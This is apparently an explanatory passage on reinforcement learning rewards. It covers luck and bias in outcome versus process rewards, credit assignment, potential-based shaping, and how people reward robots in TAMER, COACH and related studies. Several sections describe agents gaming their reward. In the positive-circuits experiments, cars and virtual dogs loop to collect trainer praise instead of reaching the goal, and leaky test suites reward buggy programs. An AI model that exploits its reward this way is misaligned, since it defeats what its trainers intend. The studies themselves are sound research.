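Even when a trainer measures results perfectly, each result depends partly on luck, so a bad action sometimes turns out better than a good one. An agent that learns from outcomes therefore needs many trials to find out which action is better. It needs fewer if the trainer scores each action by what it usually achieves, provided the trainer judges that correctly.

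### Luck in a single choice

Suppose an agent makes one choice and then sees a result Y. Write μ(a) for the average result of action a. Then

Y = μ(a) + ε

where ε is chance and averages zero. An outcome reward pays Y, while a trainer who scores the expected result pays μ(a). For any given action the two rewards have the same average, so with unlimited trials they teach the same thing. The difference is in how much they scatter. The law of total variance splits the variance of the outcome reward into two parts:

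Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | a)] + Var(E[Y | a])

E[Var(Y | a)] is the variance in outcomes due to luck, and Var(E[Y | a]) is the variance due to real differences between the actions. Only the second helps the agent choose. Rewarding each action with its expected outcome, μ(a), removes the variance due to luck.

Luck can cause most of the variation in a reward. Suppose action A succeeds 60% of the time and action B 50%, and the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the agent tries each action equally often, the variance of its reward is 0.2475, of which luck contributes 0.245 and the difference between the actions 0.0025. About 99% of the variation is therefore no help in learning which action is better.

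After one trial of each, A is ahead 30% of the time, B is ahead 20% of the time, and otherwise they tie. After n trials of each, the gap between the two observed success rates averages 0.10, with a variance of (0.24 + 0.25)/n. For a 95% chance of ranking the actions correctly, the average gap has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero (using the normal approximation), which gives

n = 1.645² × 0.49 / 0.10² ≈ 133

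The number of trials grows with the inverse square of the gap. If B succeeded 55% of the time instead, the agent would need about 528 trials of each. Jia and colleagues use a two-action choice of the same kind to show that no algorithm can avoid this growth.

A trainer who knows the success rates pays 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and the agent needs one trial of each.

### The cost of a wrong expectation

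Now suppose the trainer believes that A succeeds only 48% of the time. The trainer gives a reward of 0.48 for A and 0.50 for B, and the agent learns to choose B. More training doesn't help, because the thousandth trial of A gets the same 0.48 as the first. The trainer's score has a *bias*, b, which is the score minus the true average, here 0.48 − 0.60 = −0.12.

Averaging many outcomes reduces luck but does nothing to a bias, so there is a point at which the outcomes become the better guide. The average of n outcomes with variance σ² has an expected squared error of σ²/n, and the trainer's score has a squared error of b² however many trials there are. The averaged outcomes are therefore more accurate once

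n > σ²/b²

With a variance of 0.25 and a bias of 0.05, the break-even point is 100 trials. For the trainer who puts A at 48%, it is 0.24/0.12², or about 17 trials. If the trainer's scores also vary from trial to trial, with a variance τ² smaller than σ², the break-even point falls to (σ² − τ²)/b² trials.

| Trials of each action | Typical error of an averaged outcome (variance 0.25) | Chance of ranking A above B |
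|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 67% |
| 30 | 0.09 | 78% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 133 | 0.04 | 95% |
| 400 | 0.025 | 99.8% |

The break-even point concerns how accurately each scheme estimates an action's value, but an agent may only need to know which action is better. The trainer's errors affect that ranking only if they differ between the two actions by enough to close the gap in true value. A trainer who puts A at 55% has a bias of 0.05 but still ranks A above B from the start, and no number of outcomes can improve on that ranking. If the trainer instead puts A at 48%, the ranking is wrong every time, and outcomes are the better guide from the first trial. A trainer who overrates both actions by 20 points still ranks them correctly.

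The agent can also use both sources. The most accurate mixture gives the averaged outcomes a weight of

w = nb² / (nb² + σ²)

and the trainer's score the rest. With the same variance of 0.25 and bias of 0.05, outcomes get 9% of the weight after 10 trials, half after 100 and 91% after 1,000. The catch is that somebody has to know roughly how wrong the trainer is.

All this assumes that the gauge measures the distance to the lamp itself. If it measures the distance to the lamp's reflection, the outcome reward is also biased, and averaging won't remove that bias either.

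### A floor that makes wheels slip

Wheel slip adds luck of this kind to the lamp robot. Suppose 20% of its veers turn it the opposite way, and the trainer gives +1 for a turn towards the lamp and −1 for a turn away. The correct veer then earns

0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

on average, and the wrong veer earns −0.6. The gap is still large, and a handful of trials is enough to find it. In general, if a share p of turns go the wrong way, the correct veer earns 1 − 2p. At 40% slip, the robot needs about 33 trials of each veer for a 95% chance of ranking them correctly, at 45% about 134 and at 49% about 3,400. At 50% both veers earn zero on average and nothing can be learned. Above 50% the signs swap, and the outcome reward teaches the robot to send the opposite command, which on that floor is the one that works.

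Scoring distance gives the same turning point. With the lamp a metre to the left, a left turn gains 2 cm and a right turn loses 3 cm, so at 20% slip a left command still gains 1 cm on average. At 50% slip, all three commands lose half a centimetre on average.

A trainer who scores commands and ignores slipping gives +1 where the true average is 0.6, a bias of 0.4. Such a bias is harmless when the chance of slipping is below 50%, because it doesn't change which of the two veers ranks higher.

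Language models meet the same problem when a program checks their answers and sometimes gets it wrong. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a common training method that samples several answers to one problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They describe the checker by a single number, J, which is the share of correct answers it approves minus the share of wrong answers it approves. A checker that errs like the slipping wheels has J = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If q is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, training changes it at the rate

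dq/dt = −η (J/σ) q²(1 − q)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the reward. When J is positive, wrong answers die out, and noise only slows their decline. When J is zero there is no systematic change, and when J is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues corrupted the rewards of a small model learning to write Python and found the predicted boundary at J = 0.

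The slowdown can still be large. With a perfect checker, the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t², but with one that sometimes rejects correct answers, it falls only as 1/t. Even without noise, a model that never produces a correct answer can't learn from outcomes, because q is 1 and the formula's right-hand side is zero.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much reward noise a model tolerates. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and, with probability p, reversed all the test results for a group of answers. This multiplies the expected learning signal by 1 − 2p, leaving aside a separate penalty for badly formatted answers. Up to p = 20%, the model's average score stayed within one percentage point of the 89% it reached with clean rewards. It fell by two points at 30% and by much more from 40%.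 The uncertainty is wider than the one- and two-point differences, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

These errors were luck, because Plesner and colleagues drew them afresh each time the model saw a problem. When they replaced the tests with a small language model that predicted whether each test would pass, the best score fell from 90% to 70%. Such a judge probably repeats its mistakes on similar answers, which would be a bias, but a single training run can't show whether the score fell because of the kind of error or the number of errors.

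A reward can also be informative on average but wrong on particular tasks, because a positive J for a whole test suite doesn't guarantee a positive J for each task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the prediction of Rad and colleagues on suites that accept too many programs but still separate right from wrong overall. As predicted, wrong solutions did not become more common. Yet close to half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs, and these cases were concentrated in tasks that the experimenters could have identified beforehand.

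### When the reward comes at the end

Suppose the agent makes eleven choices in a row, each between action A, which succeeds 60% of the time, and action B, which succeeds 50%, and the trainer reports only the total number of successes. To judge its first choice, the agent compares the totals of runs that began with A and runs that began with B. The average gap is still 0.10, but each total also includes the luck of ten other steps, which raises the variance from about 0.25 to about 2.7. The agent therefore needs about 1,470 runs beginning with each action, instead of 133 trials of each. If it chooses at random at every step, it can use the same runs to judge all eleven choices, so it needs about eleven times as many runs to learn when the trainer reports only the total.

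In its simplest form, the credit-assignment problem is that the agent's record contains what it did at every step but, as *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out, not whether any step was correct.

Q-learning, the method that estimates how good each action is in each state, has a further delay. After taking action a in state s, receiving a reward r and arriving in state s′, it updates its estimate by

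Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α sets the size of the adjustment and the maximum runs over the actions available in s′. Suppose all estimates start at zero, the lamp robot follows the same eleven-step route every time, and it earns a reward only on arrival. The first run raises the estimate for the eleventh action and no other. On the second run, the tenth action leads to a state whose best action now has a positive estimate, so the tenth action's estimate rises too. The first action has to wait until the eleventh run. A trainer who gives +1 as soon as the robot turns towards the lamp raises that estimate on the first run.

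To speed up Q-learning in this way, Caironi and Dorigo supplemented the delayed reward with immediate rewards from a trainer. As with a single choice, if the trainer's rewards are simply added to the delayed reward, any mistake in them is permanent. They therefore designed two new algorithms, TL and MTL, to benefit from a trainer whose rewards are wrong or misleading in places. They tested both on a simple simulated robot that had to reach a target in a grid, and compared them with plain Q-learning and two earlier algorithms that also used a trainer.

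### Recovering step rewards from totals

A trainer may not need to score each step, however, if the agent can work out the step rewards from the totals, as in the theorem of Jia and colleagues. When the agent judges a new policy by a reward function fitted to recorded totals, the error in the policy's estimated value is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps in a run, n the number of recorded runs, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. Under this bound, if each run is twice as long, the same accuracy requires eight times as many runs.

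The factor C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, between how often the new policy would choose an action in a state and how often the recorded runs did. Suppose the recorded runs chose at random among three commands at each of eleven steps, and earlier commands had no effect on later states. A new controller that always issues the same sequence makes each of its choices three times as often as the recorded runs did, so C is 3, even though only one recorded run in 177,147 (3¹¹) contains the whole sequence. Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of single steps is enough for learning from totals. Before their theorem, there was reason to worry that such learning might require coverage of whole runs, which would be hopeless for long tasks.

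It isn't obvious why, since the fitted reward function could rate one step too high and another too low by the same amount and still match every total. But suppose that all runs pass through a doorway, with two routes in and two routes out, and that the recorded runs include all four combinations. If the function overrated one route in relative to the other, some of the four totals would be wrong. The only error that leaves all four totals correct is overrating both routes in and underrating both routes out by the same amount, and this error also cancels for any new policy. The proof extends this argument to every state that the recorded runs visit often enough.

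The argument depends on different runs passing through the same state. When a language model writes text, its state is normally everything it has written so far, so two runs that have diverged never share a state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then amounts to coverage of whole runs. Their theorem is therefore much less reassuring than its general statement suggests for models trained one word or word fragment at a time, where the choice between process and outcome supervision now matters most.

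It also leaves out factors that grow as a power of H. Ren and Xie (2026) quantify the gap in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* With step rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that sees only totals needs on the order of H⁴/ε² runs to come within ε of the best policy. The known minimum for an agent that sees each step's reward is on the order of H³/ε². The extra factor of H is unavoidable even when the agent has nothing to explore, as on a fixed chain of steps with two actions at each, much like the run of eleven choices.

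*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) counts labelled examples instead of runs. It reports that for a chain of n steps, step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about n/ln n, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. But if each step needs its own judgement, a 20-step example takes 20 judgements, so the trainer makes about three times as many judgements in total as with outcome labels.

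### When totals are not enough

The theorem of Jia and colleagues also requires the total reward to be the sum of the rewards for individual steps. Many tasks don't meet this requirement. One false step can invalidate a whole proof, and a robot that takes ten good turns towards a lamp but then drives down the stairs has still failed to reach it.

Ren and Xie study this case by multiplying the step rewards, each 0 or 1, so that a run scores 1 only if every step is right. They prove that an agent learning from recorded runs of H steps may need of the order of 2^H of them, even when coverage is good. If a run has eleven steps, each with one right and one wrong option, a random run has a 1 in 2,048 chance of getting every step right, and all other runs receive the same 0. With twenty steps the chance is about one in a million. If the trainer marks each step instead, a single run is enough to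 find the right option at every step, because the agent keeps the options marked right and switches the others.

This worst case assumes that the recorded runs are close to guesswork. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes eleven steps correctly in 31% of its runs, so its runs provide plenty of examples of both success and failure. Outcome rewards are therefore much more useful for improving a competent agent than for training one from scratch.

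Recorded runs also leave out exploration. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) find that when an agent collects its own data, totals are again almost as good as step rewards, up to a factor of about H, as long as some fixed mixture of situations and actions covers everything the possible policies would do. But fitting step rewards first and then training on them can fail. A badly fitted reward function may keep sending the agent to places where it learns nothing that would correct the function, and in the worst case the agent never recovers. Chen and colleagues propose an algorithm that fits the rewards and the value of each action together.

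They also construct tasks with only two steps that are impractical to learn from totals. If the reward depends on d features, the number of runs needed grows as d² with step rewards and exponentially in d with totals. So for some reward functions, even a one-step delay can prevent the agent from learning what it needs.

### Step rewards that preserve the best outcome

Step rewards can speed up learning, but an agent that maximises them may end up doing something other than what gives the best outcome. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give an exact condition for avoiding this. Let h be everything that has happened so far in a run. Let A_step(h) be the set of actions that lead to the largest expected sum of step rewards from then on, assuming the agent continues as well as it can, and let A_out(h) be the corresponding set for the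 final outcome. Every policy that maximises the step rewards also achieves the best outcome if and only if

A_step(h) ⊆ A_out(h) for every h

Any action that is best by the step rewards must also be among the best for the outcome. A tie counts as a failure if it includes an action that is worse for the outcome, because the agent might pick that action.

The condition concerns the sum of rewards from a point onwards, so the score for a single step can look wrong without violating it. The sums can also contain some error. If the best action beats every worse one by at least a margin m, the condition holds whenever the total value implied by the step rewards is off by less than m/2 for each action. For a choice between success rates of 60% and 50%, errors below 5 percentage points are safe. Larger errors may also be safe, depending on their direction.

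Wu, Wang and Yao tested the condition on a small task where they could compute the best policy exactly. The agent has to identify a hidden target and can take a penalty to get clues before it answers. They trained one set of models on the final outcome and another on immediate progress after each clue. The models trained on outcomes behaved most like the best policy, which plans several clues ahead, while those trained on immediate progress behaved most like a rule that picks the most immediately useful clue. The same difference appeared when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on a text version of the task.

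They then varied how much credit each action received for later progress, from myopic training at γ = 0 to full credit at γ = 1. Between γ = 0.5 and 0.7, the models switched from resembling the short-sighted rule to resembling the best policy. The last violations of the condition disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95. Behaviour changed at about the point the condition predicted, but the thresholds won't carry over to other tasks, because these tasks were small and their scoring rules were hand-written.

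### Potential-based shaping

*Reward shaping* means adding step rewards to guide an agent towards a goal. These rewards can make the wrong behaviour earn more than reaching the goal. Suppose the lamp is ten steps straight ahead, and the robot gets 1 point for each step that brings it closer, nothing for a step that takes it further away, and 5 points for arriving. Driving to the lamp earns 15 points and ends the run. A robot that drives in circles gets closer on about half its steps, so it earns about 20 points in 40 steps.

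Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The trainer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which rates how promising the state is. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the final state has a potential of zero, the discounted sum of these extra rewards over a run is always −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, because all the other potentials cancel. All runs from the same start gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the original, can make the agent prefer a worse policy unless the trainer knows more about the environment.

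For the lamp robot, a natural potential is minus the distance to the lamp. With γ = 1, the extra reward for each step is d − d′, the distance gained, so a robot that drives in a circle gains nothing overall. With γ = 0.9, the extra reward is d − 0.9d′, so a robot that stands still 100 cm from the lamp earns 100 − 90 = 10 at every step. If it stands there for ever, its discounted total is 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100, the same extra reward it would collect by driving to the lamp, so the two choices still differ only by the reward for arriving.

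Wu, Wang and Yao included a reward of this kind in their experiment, with arbitrary disturbances in the potential. Their models received feedback after each clue, as in myopic training, but still behaved most like the best policy.

Potentials also explain which step rewards a trainer can safely derive from outcomes. In one popular method for language models, a reference policy completes a partly finished piece of work many times, and the average result is used to score the latest step. That average is the step's Q-value under the reference policy. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding Q-values can lead to the wrong policy, whereas rewarding the *advantage* is safe. The advantage is the Q-value minus V, the average result the reference policy gets from the state before the step.

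A robot's choice between two doors shows the difference. Behind door A, the robot earns 1 for a careful move and 0 for a careless one. Behind door B, it earns 0.6 whatever it does. The reference policy always takes door A and always moves carelessly.

| Route | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door A, then the careful move | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Door B, then any move | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |

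Adding up the Q-values counts the 0.6 behind door B twice, once on entering and once on finishing, which makes the worse route look better. Adding up the advantages counts it only once, because each advantage is measured relative to what the robot could already expect. The advantages equal the original rewards plus potential-based shaping, with V as the potential of each state.

Shaping also lets an agent recover from a trainer's mistakes. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values come from the potential. The trainer's opinion becomes a starting guess that experience gradually overwrites. If a trainer wrongly thinks that one corner of the room is promising, the robot wastes time there at first but can still learn the best route. Experience would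 not correct a mistaken score given as an ordinary reward, such as 0.48 for an action that succeeds 60% of the time.

For the extra reward to work, the agent still needs a real outcome reward and enough trials to learn from it, and it must take later rewards into account. Under myopic training, γ is 0, so the extra reward reduces to −Φ(s). This is the same for every action in a given state, so it doesn't help the agent choose between them. A robot trained like Nexi learns only from its trainer's score for each action, so it depends entirely on those scores being right.

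## How people give reward when they train

People who train a robot with rewards mostly score the action instead of waiting for the result. They also reward actions the learner hasn't taken yet, and they praise a mediocre action if the learner used to do worse. They reward more than they punish, and a program that tries to maximize this reward can learn to avoid the goal its trainer intended.

### Rewards for the next action

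In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. It learned by Q-learning, with a discount factor of 0.75. The participants were paid according to how much of the baking Sophie could then do alone.

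The trainers couldn't tell Sophie what to do. They could only use the mouse to send rewards between −1 and +1 at any moment. They could click on an object to mark a reward as being about that object. The learning program ignored the mark, which was there to record what the trainers meant.

The instructions described these messages as feedback, so a reward marked with an object should have concerned the last object Sophie used. For eight of the 18 trainers, fewer than half of these rewards did. The clearest evidence that trainers used rewards as guidance is that 15 of them rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf in front of Sophie. There was no achievement to reward, so they can only have meant "use this next". In interviews, many said they had been trying to guide Sophie to an object.

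An ordinary learning program misinterprets these *anticipatory rewards* because it credits a reward to what has already happened. If Sophie has just put down the spoon by mistake and the trainer rewards the bowl as a hint, the program reinforces putting down the spoon. Thomaz and colleagues therefore planned a second version with separate mouse buttons for feedback and guidance. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar argument about current AI agents, since a person's feedback may be about one action, the agent's wrong guess about the person's goal, or a general preference.

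The trainers also gave mostly positive rewards, 69.8% on average. Most people favoured positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or gave up on punishment because it produced no visible reaction. All but one of the trainers still taught Sophie the task.

### TAMER: learning to predict the trainer's score

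TAMER, the method used to train Nexi, is designed for people who score actions. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes three steps.

First, the program spreads each reward over recent actions, because people take time to react. Suppose the lamp robot chooses a new command every half second, and the trainer's reaction time is equally likely to be any value between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. If the trainer presses +1 at 2.1 seconds, the event that prompted it happened between 1.3 and 1.9 seconds. A third of that window falls within the robot's third action and two thirds within its fourth, so the third action receives 0.33 and the fourth receives 0.67. The fifth action, which began at 2.0 seconds, receives nothing.

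Second, the program uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a function R̂(s, a) to these shares. The function predicts the reward the trainer would give for action a in situation s, including situations the trainer has never seen the program in.

Third, it takes the action with the highest predicted reward:

a = argmax R̂(s, a)

The program ignores later rewards because Knox and colleagues explicitly assume that every human reward is already a full judgement of an action's long-term worth. R̂ can then serve as a Q-value. For example, if a wall stands between the robot and the lamp, a sensible trainer rewards a turn towards the doorway even though it takes the robot further from the lamp. A robot that ignores later rewards can learn the detour from this trainer, but not from rewards based on its distance from the lamp after each step.

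The premise fails if the trainer gives reward only when the agent reaches the lamp. TAMER then learns to value the last action or two before the lamp, but has no reward from which to learn the earlier steps.

### Feedback on announced plans

Sophie's trainers wanted to comment on the next action, but Sophie gave no sign of what it would be. The version of TAMER in which Nexi announces its next action solves this problem. Knox and colleagues added a second record of recent events for announced actions, and the program spreads the trainer's scores over that record the same way it does over the first. A planned action has no result yet, so the trainer's score for it can't depend on one.

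Feedback on a robot's announced plans could make training safer. Suppose a robot at the top of a staircase announces "forward". The trainer presses the disapproval button for plans, the program lowers its prediction for driving forward in that position, and the robot learns to avoid the fall before it happens. A reward for outcomes the robot itself experienced could teach this only after a fall. Plan feedback could also save time in ordinary training, because Nexi lost a lot of time returning to where it had been before a bad move.

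However, the trainer has to react before the action starts, and Nexi announced only its next action. As a proof of concept, Knox and colleagues taught the physical robot two simple behaviours, facing the trainer and keeping a set distance. They did not compare training with and without feedback on plans.

### The same action, a different score

TAMER's predictions also rely on people giving an action the same score whenever the robot takes it in the same situation. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people score that way. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Participants scored each step on a slider from −50, for punishment, to +50, for praise and treats.

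The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds, some participants saw a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green squares, some an "alright" dog that took an unnecessary detour around them, and some a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the detour, so all participants saw the same first step. On average, they scored that step +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if alright and −10.8 if good. The difference between the last two scores could be chance, but participants clearly scored the step higher if the dog had been bad.

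No fixed score for each action can fit these results. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people score something close to an action's advantage over what the learner would normally do. The lamp robot shows what this implies. With the lamp on its left, veering left gains 2 cm, going straight loses 0.5 cm and veering right loses 3 cm. If the trainer considers only this step, the advantage of each command depends on the robot's present habit:

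| Robot's present habit | Veer left | Go straight | Veer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always veers right | +5 | +2.5 | 0 |
| Always goes straight | +2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Always veers left | 0 | −2.5 | −5 |

A trainer teaching a robot to veer left will praise it for going straight if it used to veer right, but reprimand it for going straight if it had already learned to veer left. The trainer also reduces the reward for veering left as it becomes a habit, and can eventually stop giving it.

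COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, uses each score to adjust the policy directly. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, π(s, a) for the probability of taking action a in situation s, and f for the trainer's feedback, the adjustment is

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where α sets the step size and ∇π is the direction in which changing θ makes the action more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning one that no small adjustment improves. The trainer has to judge the learner's present policy by watching it.

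In TAMER, by contrast, fading praise lowers the estimated value of the action. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They gave it many quick rewards for staying still in front of a pink ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when they gave it one more reward for doing so, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the program had predicted, so the predicted reward for staying fell below that for moving. With COACH, any positive reward for staying would have strengthened that behaviour.

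They then used COACH to teach the TurtleBot five behaviours:

- approach the ball when it was far away and back off when it was near
- back away from the ball when it was near and turn away when it was far
- follow the ball
- go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder
- drive to the cylinder

Each training session took less than two minutes. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, using features that its program computed from the camera image. The trainer couldn't see these features but could score the robot's movements by watching the robot, the ball and the cylinder.

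For the last behaviour, the trainer used the ball as a lure, a method borrowed from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball, and the trainer then led it to the cylinder and gave it a special reward of +4. An ordinary reward of +1 mainly affected the previous second or so of behaviour, because its influence halved with every half second further back. The influence of the +4 halved only with every four minutes or slightly less, so it reinforced the whole approach. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

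TAMER learned the first three behaviours but failed on the other two, which the trainer had built up from parts. The comparison favours COACH because the only trainer was a co-author who used the strategies COACH was designed for. It doesn't show how well a newcomer would do with either method.

People seem to judge decisions in a similar way when they compare two stretches of behaviour in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares two models of these choices. Under the usual model, people prefer the stretch with the larger sum of rewards. Under the other, they prefer the stretch with less *regret*, meaning that its decisions were closer to the best available. The regret model fitted people's choices better and led to better policies.

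*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that if people judge by regret, a program that assumes they add up rewards will learn the advantage of each action relative to the best policy instead of a reward. This mistake can be harmless, because an agent that maximises the sum of exact advantages still chooses the best actions. By definition, the best action has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative one.

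### Reward as a message

A dog owner who gives a treat might be offering an incentive or saying "yes, that's right". In *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, Ho tested which of these people have in mind. Participants taught virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. A dog that understands rewards as messages would do whatever earned a "yes", but one that wants as much reward as possible might walk almost to the house, cut back through the garden and walk up the path again, provided the praise for the path outweighed the scolding for the garden.

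In Ho's first experiment, 39 people scored 24 single moves, each by a different dog, so that no dog's history could influence the scores. Ho added up each person's scores around the loop. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 and averaged +1.20, where the highest possible score for one move was +1. Seventeen people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 17 rewarded any move that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the house. Only one person's scores followed the pattern that suits a dog trying to maximise its treats.

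When Ho asked, 92% of participants said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all, so they had not simply misjudged how much a dog dislikes scolding. They apparently knew that a treat-seeking dog would find the loop worthwhile, but didn't expect the dog to think of their rewards that way. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) later developed the same contrast.

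Teaching one dog over many days reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In an experiment with 41 people, the dog improved for four days and then performed perfectly for seven. The next day it walked the loop, and 21 people still gave it a positive total reward. Over the seven perfect days, 17 people clearly reduced their rewards, as the advantage model predicts once a behaviour has become a habit, but only three of them stopped altogether. The advantage therefore predicts whether people will praise or scold better than it predicts how much praise they will give.

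### Positive circuits

A learning program that treats the rewards people give as outcome rewards, and adds up those it expects in future, will find a loop of actions that earns more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They concluded that a program can't treat human reward as ordinary reward, and suggested that the field might eventually need another word for it.

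Suppose a trainer's scores around a loop average 0.5 per step. An agent that circles for ever expects a return of

0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

The return from circling is 5 when γ is 0.9, 50 when γ is 0.99, and infinite when γ is 1. If the task ends at the goal, the rewards end too, so an agent one step from the goal will finish only if the reward for finishing exceeds the return from circling. With γ at 0.99, the trainer would have to press the +1 button more than 50 times for the final step. With γ at 0, the reward for finishing has to exceed only 0.5, which is why TAMER's myopia protects it from this problem.

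The problem arises only when trainers give more reward than punishment overall, and nearly all do. In two earlier experiments that Knox and Stone re-examined, 45 of 46 people did so, including eight whose Tetris-playing agents usually cleared fewer than ten lines a game.

To see what an agent would do with such rewards, Knox and Stone took TAMER's record of how 19 of these people had trained a simulated car to climb a hill. They fitted a reward function to each person's scores and had another program maximise it with different values of γ. With γ at 1, the car did well at first but then got worse, and it never reached the top in the last 500 of its 4,000 attempts with any of the 19 reward functions. With γ at 0.99, it failed in all of the last 500 attempts with 18 of the 19 functions. The failing cars generally collected more reward than the successful ones. Knox and Stone watched five of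 the failures at γ = 1, and all five cars were going in circles.

These people had trained a myopic learner, though, and might have scored a far-sighted one differently. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 new trainers each teach an agent that used a particular γ from the start. The agent moved on a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Success again fell as γ rose. At the highest values, most trainers gave more punishment than reward, and one, with γ at 0.9, reported that only the punishment key had worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 created at least one loop with a positive total reward.

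### Making the goal lead to more reward

One way to prevent loops is to give only negative rewards, so that the agent does best by finishing as soon as possible. But it will then take the quickest way to end the task, even if that means falling into a pit. Knox and Stone wanted the trainer to be free to decide which endings were good, so they made the agent experience reaching the goal as a step back to the start, where it can keep earning rewards.

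Making the task never end works because generous scoring then doesn't favour any particular behaviour. If a trainer adds the same bonus c to every score in a task that ends, the agent has a reason to delay, because a longer run collects more bonuses. When the task never ends, every policy gains the same c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the best policy stays the best.

Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, keeps TAMER's first two steps but plans ahead when it chooses an action. It estimates the value V of each square by repeatedly applying

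V(s) ← max [R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)]

where the maximum runs over actions, the sum runs over possible next squares, and T is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The program updated all 30 squares about 40 times for every move the agent made. To do this it needs to know T, so the designer must supply an account of what each command does.

Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with VI-TAMER and a task that never ended, using 107 trainers. High values of γ no longer hurt performance, as long as γ was below 1. With γ at 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the goal five times within 300 moves, the highest success rate of any group.

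They then tested what these successful agents had learned. When they started each agent from ten squares off the best route, 18 of the 19 reached the goal from every square. When they blocked the best route, nine of the 19 found another way to the goal. Only one of the 14 successful agents trained with γ at 0.9 did, and none of those trained with lower values. The far-sighted agents seem to have learned something about where the goal was, as well as which moves to make. They may also have visited more of the grid during training, which would partly explain their advantage in the first test.

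Knox and Stone argue for teaching by outcomes because a myopic learner forces the trainer to "micromanage". A far-sighted learner could work out the route itself from a simple rule, such as −1 for every move and 0 on reaching the goal. It could also find a better route than the trainer knew, or a new one when something blocks the old. Their experiment shows that agents can gain some of these benefits from ordinary human scores, but the trainers were free to score every move, and the experiment didn't measure whether the trainers' work became easier.

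The remedy is also hard to scale. In a large task, a program can't keep updating the value of every situation, so it has to concentrate on those near its current position. When Knox and Stone tried a planner of this kind on the same grid, it took a median of 250 moves to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. They suspect that generous rewards made the squares near the agent look good, while distant squares kept their initial value of zero, so the agent stayed where it was. They still recommend myopic learning for practical use.

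### What the trainer thinks the learner is doing

Another approach is to leave the learning program unchanged and help the trainer see how it uses rewards. In a further experiment, Ho had people train virtual dogs that did learn from the scores they were given. Some dogs were programmed to treat a reward as a comment on the action, and others to maximise their total reward. When the dogs sometimes made random moves, people kept rewarding both kinds in the same way, and the dogs that maximised reward did worse.

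When Ho removed the random moves, some trainers noticed that their dog was chasing treats. They cut the rewards for intermediate steps until the dog no longer gained by looping, and their dogs learned the task. Of the 55 people whose dogs planned ahead to maximise reward, 31 got at least one perfect day, compared with everyone who trained the simplest kind of dog that treated rewards as comments. Most learners have to explore, however, so trainers will rarely see so clearly what the learner is pursuing.

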